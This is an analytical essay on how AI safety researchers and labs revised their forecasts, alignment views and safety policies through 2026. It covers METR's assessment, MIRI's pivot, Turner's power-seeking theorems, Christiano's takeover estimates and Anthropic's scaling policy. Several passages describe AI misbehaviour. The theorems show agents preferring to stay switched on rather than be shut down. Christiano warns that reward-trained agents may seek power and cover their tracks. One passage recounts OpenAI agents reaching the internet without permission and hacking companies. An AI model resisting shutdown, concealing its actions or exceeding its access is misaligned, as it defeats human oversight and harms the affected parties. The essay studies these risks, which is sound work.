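Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, revised his timelines in both directions within a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching time horizons of eight hours by August. Progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

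By the following spring he had changed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A footnote gives 30% for a slightly weaker milestone and perhaps 26% for full automation, so the like-for-like change is from about 15% to roughly 26%.

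Greenblatt also concluded that he had underestimated AI time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passes, so its bad decisions do little lasting harm. When he tried this on two large software projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality.

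He also cited evidence against short timelines, noting that AI systems still had poor judgment in many areas and that their judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", since a week of further thought had moved him some way back toward longer timelines. His median for the weaker milestone was early 2031, while Cotra's median for a similar milestone was early 2030.

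### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers couldn't check most of the basis for these estimates.

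The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called this the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She argued that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' labor. Part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, so if these don't accelerate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. The simple model she used weights the two equally, so the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in results, or about four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so her rough final estimate was a tenfold speedup in labor. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about twelve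 times.

The AI Futures Project followed on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would arrive before 2029. With such a system, a company would do better, roughly speaking, with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. By the November update, every author thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their credences in TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

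They estimated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. The team concluded that the model was wrong, rather than blaming bad luck, and looked for the fault without reaching a firm answer. In the meantime they kept the model and applied Bayes's rule by discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and later dates when they also required a plausible speedup for the previous May. Simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid 2028.

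Davidson (2026) also revised his view, writing in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realized. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revisions but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. In Karnofsky's terms, he was saying they had been mistaken and not merely wrong. But AI companies have an interest in describing their progress as rapid, so it was reasonable to give more weight to METR's outside assessment. The redactions made that assessment less independent than it looked, though, because readers had to trust METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic had chosen to withhold.

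### What moved the forecasts

Researchers mainly cited new data for their revisions in 2026. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project responded to Opus 4.6, and METR's assessment prompted most of the changes in November. Lifland attributes his longer timelines in the second half of 2025 mostly to changes in the model, though he also mentions evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down ("downlift").

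Conversation and reflection influenced these revisions more than readers would guess from the charts and models. Lifland thinks his median fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 because of an argument Lifland had been developing with a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic. He suspected the argument persuaded him because a recent slowdown in one part of AI training had already shaped his intuitions. The following August, Kokotajlo gave a median of late 2029 and mentioned a good conversation with Greenblatt.

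Researchers sometimes explain small changes in more detail than large ones. Lifland's largest change was from 2050 to 2038, and he writes that he has forgotten exactly why he made it, though he suggests that GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 update may have contributed. The team's later changes of a year or two come with lists of parameters.

Kokotajlo moved his median AGI forecast from 2027 to the end of 2030, and by November 2026 his team was again treating 2027 as a serious possibility. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the first part of a similar swing across the field. Forecasts shortened in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened again in the second half of the year. A reversal can be a sound response to conflicting evidence, though statisticians can test whether a series of probability estimates has moved more than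 it should.

When these forecasters revise their timelines in the same direction, their agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share much of the same evidence. They all rely heavily on METR's measurements, and they read and advise one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her November post, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on it.

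## How have researchers revised their views on the difficulty of alignment and on their own agendas?

Views about how hard alignment is may never be tested conclusively, unlike forecasts of AI progress, which can eventually be checked against events. Researchers can study only the systems that exist, and they disagree about how much success with those would prove about a superintelligence. When they change their minds, the clearest sign is often a change in their work.

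### MIRI gives up on its main research

MIRI has changed its plan several times. It began in 2000 by trying to hasten smarter-than-human AI, then turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky changed his mind. For years afterward, it planned to build the first safe superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky summed up the reasoning in a 2011 video: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

In 2017 MIRI's staff began new research into a different foundation for AI, one they would understand well enough to align from the start, instead of trying to align large neural networks after the fact. They kept most of this work private because they feared it would help others build powerful AI.

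In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported that the push had largely failed. Progress had been slow, and the organization's leaders would now look for something more promising. A smaller group continued technical work on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to act on them.

MIRI made a larger change in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy first, communication second and research third. It now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and officials had grown more willing to discuss the dangers of AI since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

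MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own solution, but they still stood by their account of the problem. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), says that MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. A month later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a bestselling book with the same message. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), reports that a congressman held up the book in the House. Critics accuse MIRI of also changing what it says about AI and human values without announcing it, but its strategy statements were open about the change of plan.

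The 2020 statement is weakest in explaining why the research failed. Because MIRI had kept the research private, outsiders couldn't tell whether the approach was unsound or just too hard for the people who tried it. The secrecy may have been prudent, but it kept other researchers from learning much from the failure.

### Turner and the power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner thinks people have learned the wrong thing from his best-known work, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which he and his colleagues published in 2021, when he was a doctoral student. The paper formalized an old argument in AI safety that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its options open.

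A small example shows how the theorems work. A robot can let people switch it off, in which case it stays off forever, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in state B or state C. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in some order. There are six ways to assign the points:

- in two of them, being off is worth the most, so the best plan is to switch off;
- in the other four, B or C is worth the most, so the best plan is to stay on.

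Staying on is therefore the best plan for two thirds of these goals. If the robot could reach nine states by staying on, the share would be nine tenths. The robot stays on more often because staying on leads to more of the possible outcomes, even though nothing in the example gives it a desire to survive. The theorems extend this counting argument to a large class of environments with the right kind of symmetry. In them, an agent's *power* means how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals.

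Turner later objected to people who cited the theorems as evidence that real AI systems will seek power. The theorems describe *optimal policies*, which get the highest possible reward, and training a neural network doesn't generally produce one. They also count reward functions as if each were a goal a system might have. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward is a signal that strengthens some patterns of computation in a network and weakens others. A network trained with a reward may end up pursuing something else, or may have no single coherent goal. If so, a count of reward functions is weak evidence of which networks training is likely to produce.

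He changed his mind about the relevance of the proofs but did not claim to have found an error in them. Their relevance is easy to overstate in a field where much of the early argument was theoretical. He and Prasad Tadepalli had already shown in a second paper that the tendency doesn't require perfect optimization. Similar results hold for many ways of making decisions that can be redirected toward different outcomes. But applying the results to trained networks still requires showing that the networks can be redirected in this way.

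As his view changed, Turner began studying how training shapes a network's values, and then experimented with changing a model's behavior by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. He came to treat whether AI systems seek power as a question about particular training methods and the networks they produce.

### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, reported disappointing results for one of its main tools and gave it lower priority.

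At any point in its work, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large dictionary. In a typical version, training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

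where λ sets how heavily to penalize each extra feature. The hope was that the features would match concepts that people understand, such as "this text is in French" or "the user is asking for something dangerous". Researchers could then read off what the model was thinking about.

Many earlier evaluations tested how well SAEs reconstructed a model's internal numbers or whether people could understand the features. The DeepMind team instead tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training examples. They compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with weights fitted to labeled examples.

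The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, the detector did well on familiar prompts but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

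The test covered only one task, and it favored the probe by supplying the labeled examples that a probe needs. An SAE doesn't need them and might reveal something nobody thought to look for. The team did find SAEs useful for spotting flaws in datasets, and kept them as one tool among several. This is still an unusually clear public update, because the team named a method, a task and a simpler alternative, and other researchers could rerun the comparison.

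In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader shift away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The SAE result had shown that a field can spend a long time refining an elegant tool without comparing it with a simple one. The team would now start from problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, choose tasks on which it could measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

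### Ngo's case against his own field

Richard Ngo, by contrast, thinks alignment researchers became too practical over the last decade. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 as a research engineer and OpenAI in 2021, and took up agent foundations about two years ago. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026), published in February, he called it a significant mistake that Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, had pushed so hard for engagement with the machine learning way of thinking. His series *What just happened?*, which began in August, expands this criticism into a history of the field.

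Ngo starts with the field's stated plan to advance alignment faster than *capabilities*, or what AI systems can do. He thinks early rationalists were good at the kind of science this required. They took simple ideas that academics found strange, such as an AI with goals of its own, and built on them. Engineers can improve today's systems without such concepts, but Ngo sees no reason to expect those improvements to carry over to a superintelligence.

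The field then sought prestigious allies, and Ngo considers Karnofsky the central example. Karnofsky had dismissed MIRI for years because it lacked expert endorsement, and changed his mind when some experts endorsed Bostrom's book. Ngo thinks Karnofsky then made a very similar mistake with Open Philanthropy's money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, so MIRI got less than a tenth of the total. The $30 million was 3% of the billion dollars in pledges OpenAI had announced, but about 23% of the roughly $133 million in donations it reportedly received.

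In the second post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), Ngo credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual case for working on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that developers build without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. Christiano helped develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers hoped it would be a first step toward supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. According to Ngo, the next step mostly never happened, while RLHF became standard in commercial chatbots.

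He finds the same pattern at three companies:

- At OpenAI, researchers with safety motives worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make it more honest. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
- At DeepMind, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model, and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF.
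- At Anthropic, the first paper presented a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a direct attack on alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic had to build a capable assistant before it had anything to align.

Ngo spends much of the post on how researchers justified this work. One common argument appealed to an *overhang*, a gap between what people could build with existing resources and what they have built so far. If the gap closes suddenly, AI could become dangerous very quickly, so it might be safer to use up the easy progress now. But this argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, will slow progress later. Different people used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, and each assumed that something other than what they were advancing would limit progress. Ngo adds that many of them now take seriously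 the possibility that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. If it could, they were wrong to rely on a shortage of chips to slow progress.

He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goal *pessimization*. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, but he concludes that people who pessimize, and communities that don't hold them to account, should not be trusted with great power. He would give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry, and he asks researchers to publish the beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can see when events have disproved those beliefs.

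Ngo's account of who worked on what is better supported than his account of what difference the work made. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. Ngo replies that in an OpenAI study, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of RLHF, since RLHF had trained the small model to please that kind of rater.

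One reader suggested that advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to inspire some people to race for it. If so, even a wise community might have ended up with a poor ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. This objection doesn't undermine Ngo's criticism of the overhang arguments, because that criticism concerns reasoning that people could have examined at the time. His verdict on the field as a whole depends more on whether a better path existed.

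Ngo thinks that path was agent foundations. He acknowledges that he now works in the field, though he dismissed it for his first five years in AI safety. One reader, whose early result underlies a paper Ngo admires, called the subject extremely fun mathematics and philosophy but doubted that it had much to do with aligning the systems companies are building.

Ngo includes his own failings. He says that prestige and proximity to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While preparing the post, he found that he had once strongly downvoted an article questioning the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and he was horrified by how sycophantic he had been. He also withdrew a claim about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after readers sent him further evidence. He writes that almost none of the field's most influential figures, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have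 written a retrospective. Yudkowsky did publish a long account of his errors in 2008, and Karnofsky published one in 2016, but both came too early to cover most of the decade Ngo is asking about.

### Wei Dai's objection

The most prominent reply came from Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and early contributor to LessWrong. He thought Ngo had given too little weight to how bad people in general, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy. Ngo faulted Karnofsky for being misled for eight years, but for a comparable period MIRI planned to build a self-improving superintelligence with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, Wei Dai argued, it would have been funding an attempt to do this.

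Wei Dai had opposed MIRI's plan for a small team to build Friendly AI since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argued that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small group working quickly and in secret can't properly check its own reasoning. He drew a comparison with cryptography, where experts have found fatal flaws in published systems years after someone supposedly proved them secure. He also thinks it was lucky that MIRI's ideas didn't come closer to working. He credits Yudkowsky with changing his mind, but notes that this sometimes took years and that the new position could also be seriously wrong.

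Ngo replied that he mainly blamed Karnofsky for making a similar mistake straight after correcting the first one. He also asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Most importantly, he argued that the plan would "fail gracefully", because MIRI would have nothing dangerous to build unless it first solved agent foundations, and solving them would help everyone understand the problem much better.

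Wei Dai's evidence for 2016 was indirect. MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and, as far as he could find, didn't clearly retract it until much later. A former employee had also told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push toward AGI. He conceded that by 2016 MIRI was moving toward a more limited AI that would carry out a particular task.

Ngo's point about failing gracefully is a good defense of MIRI's effects but a weaker one of its judgment, which Wei Dai was questioning. MIRI's research seems to have done little to speed up AI, although Yudkowsky's introductions helped DeepMind's founders reach an early investor. But a plan can be harmless because its first step is too hard and still be reckless if that step succeeds. The quality of the early rationalists' main plan matters to Ngo's argument because he presents them as a model of clear thinking.

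He complained that Wei Dai's comment engaged with little of what he had written, but he used it in the second post. There he writes that MIRI seems to have justified its own attempt to build AGI by arguing that prosaic alignment was infeasible, and he refers readers to the comment for details. This adds one of MIRI's strategic errors to the history but doesn't change the overall verdict.

### Updates toward optimism

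Other researchers have become more hopeful, including two described in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

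The midpoint of Dalrymple's range for the probability of extinction fell from 45% to 6.5%, which lowers the odds from about 0.82 to about 0.07. To justify this by Bayes's rule, his new evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely in a world where AI doesn't cause extinction as in one where it does. The good behavior of chatbots could hardly be such strong evidence on its own, because many pessimists also expect AI systems to behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to. A person can also revise an estimate this much after deciding that an old argument was bad, but then the explanation has to identify the argument.

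*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a more moderate version of the same shift. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of how language models turned out and the progress people have made in aligning them. Some older fears assumed a kind of AI that developers haven't built. The post ranks problems by the years of work they take, with AI safety above the steam engine but probably below the Apollo program. Though less worried, the author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done and concludes that at the current rate it won't be finished before superintelligence arrives.

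Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple also changed their minds before the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission that spring and hacked other companies in July. Those incidents are some evidence against the view that current methods will be enough, and they seem to be part of what worried Christiano.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano was known as the field's leading moderate. He expected AI to improve gradually, and thought researchers had a reasonable chance of aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning. But he was never sure of a good outcome. In February 2023 he gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). That April, in *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without giving a time frame.

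Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which he estimated at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His first main reason was that AI might soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligence within months. His second was that companies were training agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks, as recent incidents suggested. Christiano and Turner make different assumptions about what reward does to a network.

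On 9 November, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with the point he considered most important, that there was a "high risk" of AI taking over within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in control, and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. A week later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026). He thought it was significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead, and saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down.

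| Date | Chance of AI takeover or loss of control | Period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 22% | no deadline |
| September 2026 | 4% | one year |
| September 2026 | 15% | three years |
| November 2026 | about 10% | one year |

Christiano's estimates from 2023 and September 2026 cover different periods, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean he had become less worried. If he still thought the total risk was 22%, a 15% risk within three years would mean that about two thirds of it (15 ÷ 22) fell in those three years. Much of the change could therefore be in his timelines, with little change in how hard he thinks alignment is.

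The increase from 4% to about 10% is a cleaner comparison because both estimates cover one year. If nothing else in his September forecast changed, it would raise the three-year risk from 15% to about 20%:

1 − 0.90 × (0.85 ÷ 0.96) ≈ 20%

"High risk" in Toronto is therefore compatible with what he had written two months earlier, and may not have been a new estimate.

Christiano said his view had changed, mainly because the situation had. He told Patel that we had moved from "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" to a severe risk within six to twelve months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to METR's recent findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. In Karnofsky's terms, Christiano was not calling his earlier view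 mistaken. He contrasted his 10% estimate with 1%, not with his own earlier 4%, so a listener would have had to look up how much his estimate had changed.

Reporters made Christiano's change of view sound more like a reversal. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted his September statement with his longstanding belief that AI would take off gradually and that people could make it safe. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), in Forbes Australia, presented the lectures as a sign of a "rapidly collapsing safety timeline". Readers of Christiano's statement on LessWrong argued over whether he had ever been an optimist. One remembered him as the main counterweight to Yudkowsky but quoted a 2016 post in which he wrote that he was "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble. He had been optimistic compared with Yudkowsky, but most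 people outside the field would have found his estimates alarming.

His new position also makes his tone harder to interpret. One of those readers thought the September statement was softer than it would have been if he weren't a director of OpenAI. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, and he went further than in September, arguing that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized his message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The 10% figure, by contrast, allows for the possibility that they slow down.

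## What do organizations say when they reverse themselves?

A company that changes course usually publishes an unsigned statement about what "we" used to think, so outsiders can't tell who held the old view or when the people in charge gave it up. When Christiano revised his estimate of the danger, readers knew whose opinion had changed. Companies also make promises, which forecasters rarely do. OpenAI announced a change of belief in 2025 and Anthropic withdrew a promise in 2026, and in both cases people who knew the company well disputed its account.

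### OpenAI and the history of GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of its principles published in March 2025, opens with a change of mind. The company "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

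If AGI arrives in one jump, a company can only practice for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. If progress is gradual, the company can release each system, learn from how people use and misuse it, and apply the lessons to the next one. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*. Its example of the older, more cautious approach was GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019.

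Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, praised most of the document but thought it misrepresented the GPT-2 release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he thought was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He wrote that none of the caution had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

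Brundage also worried that if OpenAI's past caution looked like the by-product of a discarded theory, the next person to urge caution would seem alarmist and would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

### What OpenAI wrote in 2019

The 2025 document is right about the reason OpenAI gave at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that the company was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post that made a case for release, OpenAI said it feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. These worries concerned GPT-2 and similar models, and they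 would have made sense whether AGI was going to arrive suddenly or gradually.

The rest of the 2019 record also supports Brundage. Six months later, OpenAI described a "staged release strategy". It had released a 774-million-parameter version, about half the size of the full model, and planned to release the full model within a few months unless it changed its mind because of its research partners' findings or misuse of the smaller version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the stages gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and benefits as the models got larger. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's six-month report, the company had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

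In OpenAI's favor, it called the original decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", which suggests that it was partly practicing for more capable models. But practice is useful whether those models arrive suddenly or gradually. Some of OpenAI's staff may also have had a sudden AGI in mind without mentioning it in the public explanation. Brundage was in a good position to know, but he co-wrote the report on staged release, so he was also defending his own work.

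Brundage went too far in treating the 2019 release of GPT-2 as fully consistent with OpenAI's current philosophy. In 2019, OpenAI held back a finished model while it gathered evidence from smaller versions. Under iterative deployment, it normally gathers evidence by releasing the system, although it says it may limit a risky one to trusted users or a secure setting. Both approaches involve learning from use, but they differ in what OpenAI does while evidence is missing. That difference supports Brundage's worry about the burden of proof better than his claim that nothing had changed does.

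Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Nolan that the new approach, iterative deployment, works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. If a system is much more capable than its predecessor, experience with the old one may be a poor guide to the new one.

OpenAI could have settled much of this dispute by citing something it wrote before it changed its mind. It didn't date the change, cite a document that stated the old view, or explain what new evidence had persuaded it. Readers can't tell whether a new view of AGI led the company to change its conduct, or whether it changed its conduct first and then described the past in a way that made the change look natural.

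### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted AI systems into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models required stricter safeguards. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, including during training. If the model approached the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it until they were.

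In its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more powerful systems outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

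Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger safeguards moved into the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept the safeguards already in place, known as ASL-3, which are mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

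The change was more gradual than the first and latest versions alone suggest. In 2023, the only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. In October 2024, it widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the versions for the research organization GovAI, that the wider exception was in a footnote. The company's list of notable changes for the October 2024 version doesn't mention it.

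| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How rivals' conduct could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safety measures | Rivals' conduct determines whether the commitment applies |

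The conditional promises in version 3.0 cover only the most capable models. They leave out the situation Anthropic seems to worry about most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.4, released in July, still contained the conditional promises.

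### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that safety is a collective action problem, in which what one company can achieve depends on what the others do. If it paused while its rivals carried on, it said, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

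In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three more specific difficulties:

- It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
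- Some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had concluded that its highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

METR's assessment in November shows how hard it can be to judge a threshold. In April, Anthropic had defined one threshold partly as AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. METR's estimate of a doubled pace, with AI behind about 80% of the acceleration, implies that research would have gone at about 1.2 times the historical rate without AI. AI was therefore multiplying the pace by

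2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, so the threshold of 2 falls between the two results. This is only an illustration, because METR and Anthropic weren't measuring exactly the same thing and Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. But even a careful outside assessment might not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

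In its announcement, Anthropic was candid about these problems but vague about what it was giving up. It mentioned requirements that are "very hard to meet unilaterally" and promised "more realistic unilateral commitments", but it never used the word "pause". Anthropic was clearer in the policy itself, where it wrote that the previous version had committed it to keeping risk at acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have missed that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise it once called the most notable.

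### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 account of changing his mind was unusually complete, led the work on version 3. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 but didn't join Anthropic full-time until January 2025. In a personal defense published the same day as the new policy, he took significant responsibility for the change and said he was excited about it, not sad.

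He argued that the old policy had given Anthropic a bad incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down drastically, perhaps for years, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed a threshold or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Under version 3, Anthropic publishes regular *Risk Reports* on how dangerous it thinks its models are, and an unfavorable conclusion doesn't automatically force it to stop.

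This is a real problem, but any rule with serious consequences gives people a reason to deny that they have triggered it. A common solution is to let someone else judge. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers models above its threshold for automated research and the public version is heavily redacted. Since April, the trust that helps govern the company has also been able to request a review at other times. Karnofsky replied that few organizations have both the expertise and the independence to do this well, and that Anthropic was trying out reviews before it had to. That is a reasonable case for starting slowly, but for now Anthropic judges itself.

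He also defended the old policy's record. Anthropic had built much better protection against attempts to trick its models into helping with weapons, which he believed it wouldn't have done without something like the policy. He concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. So Anthropic now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals it says it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

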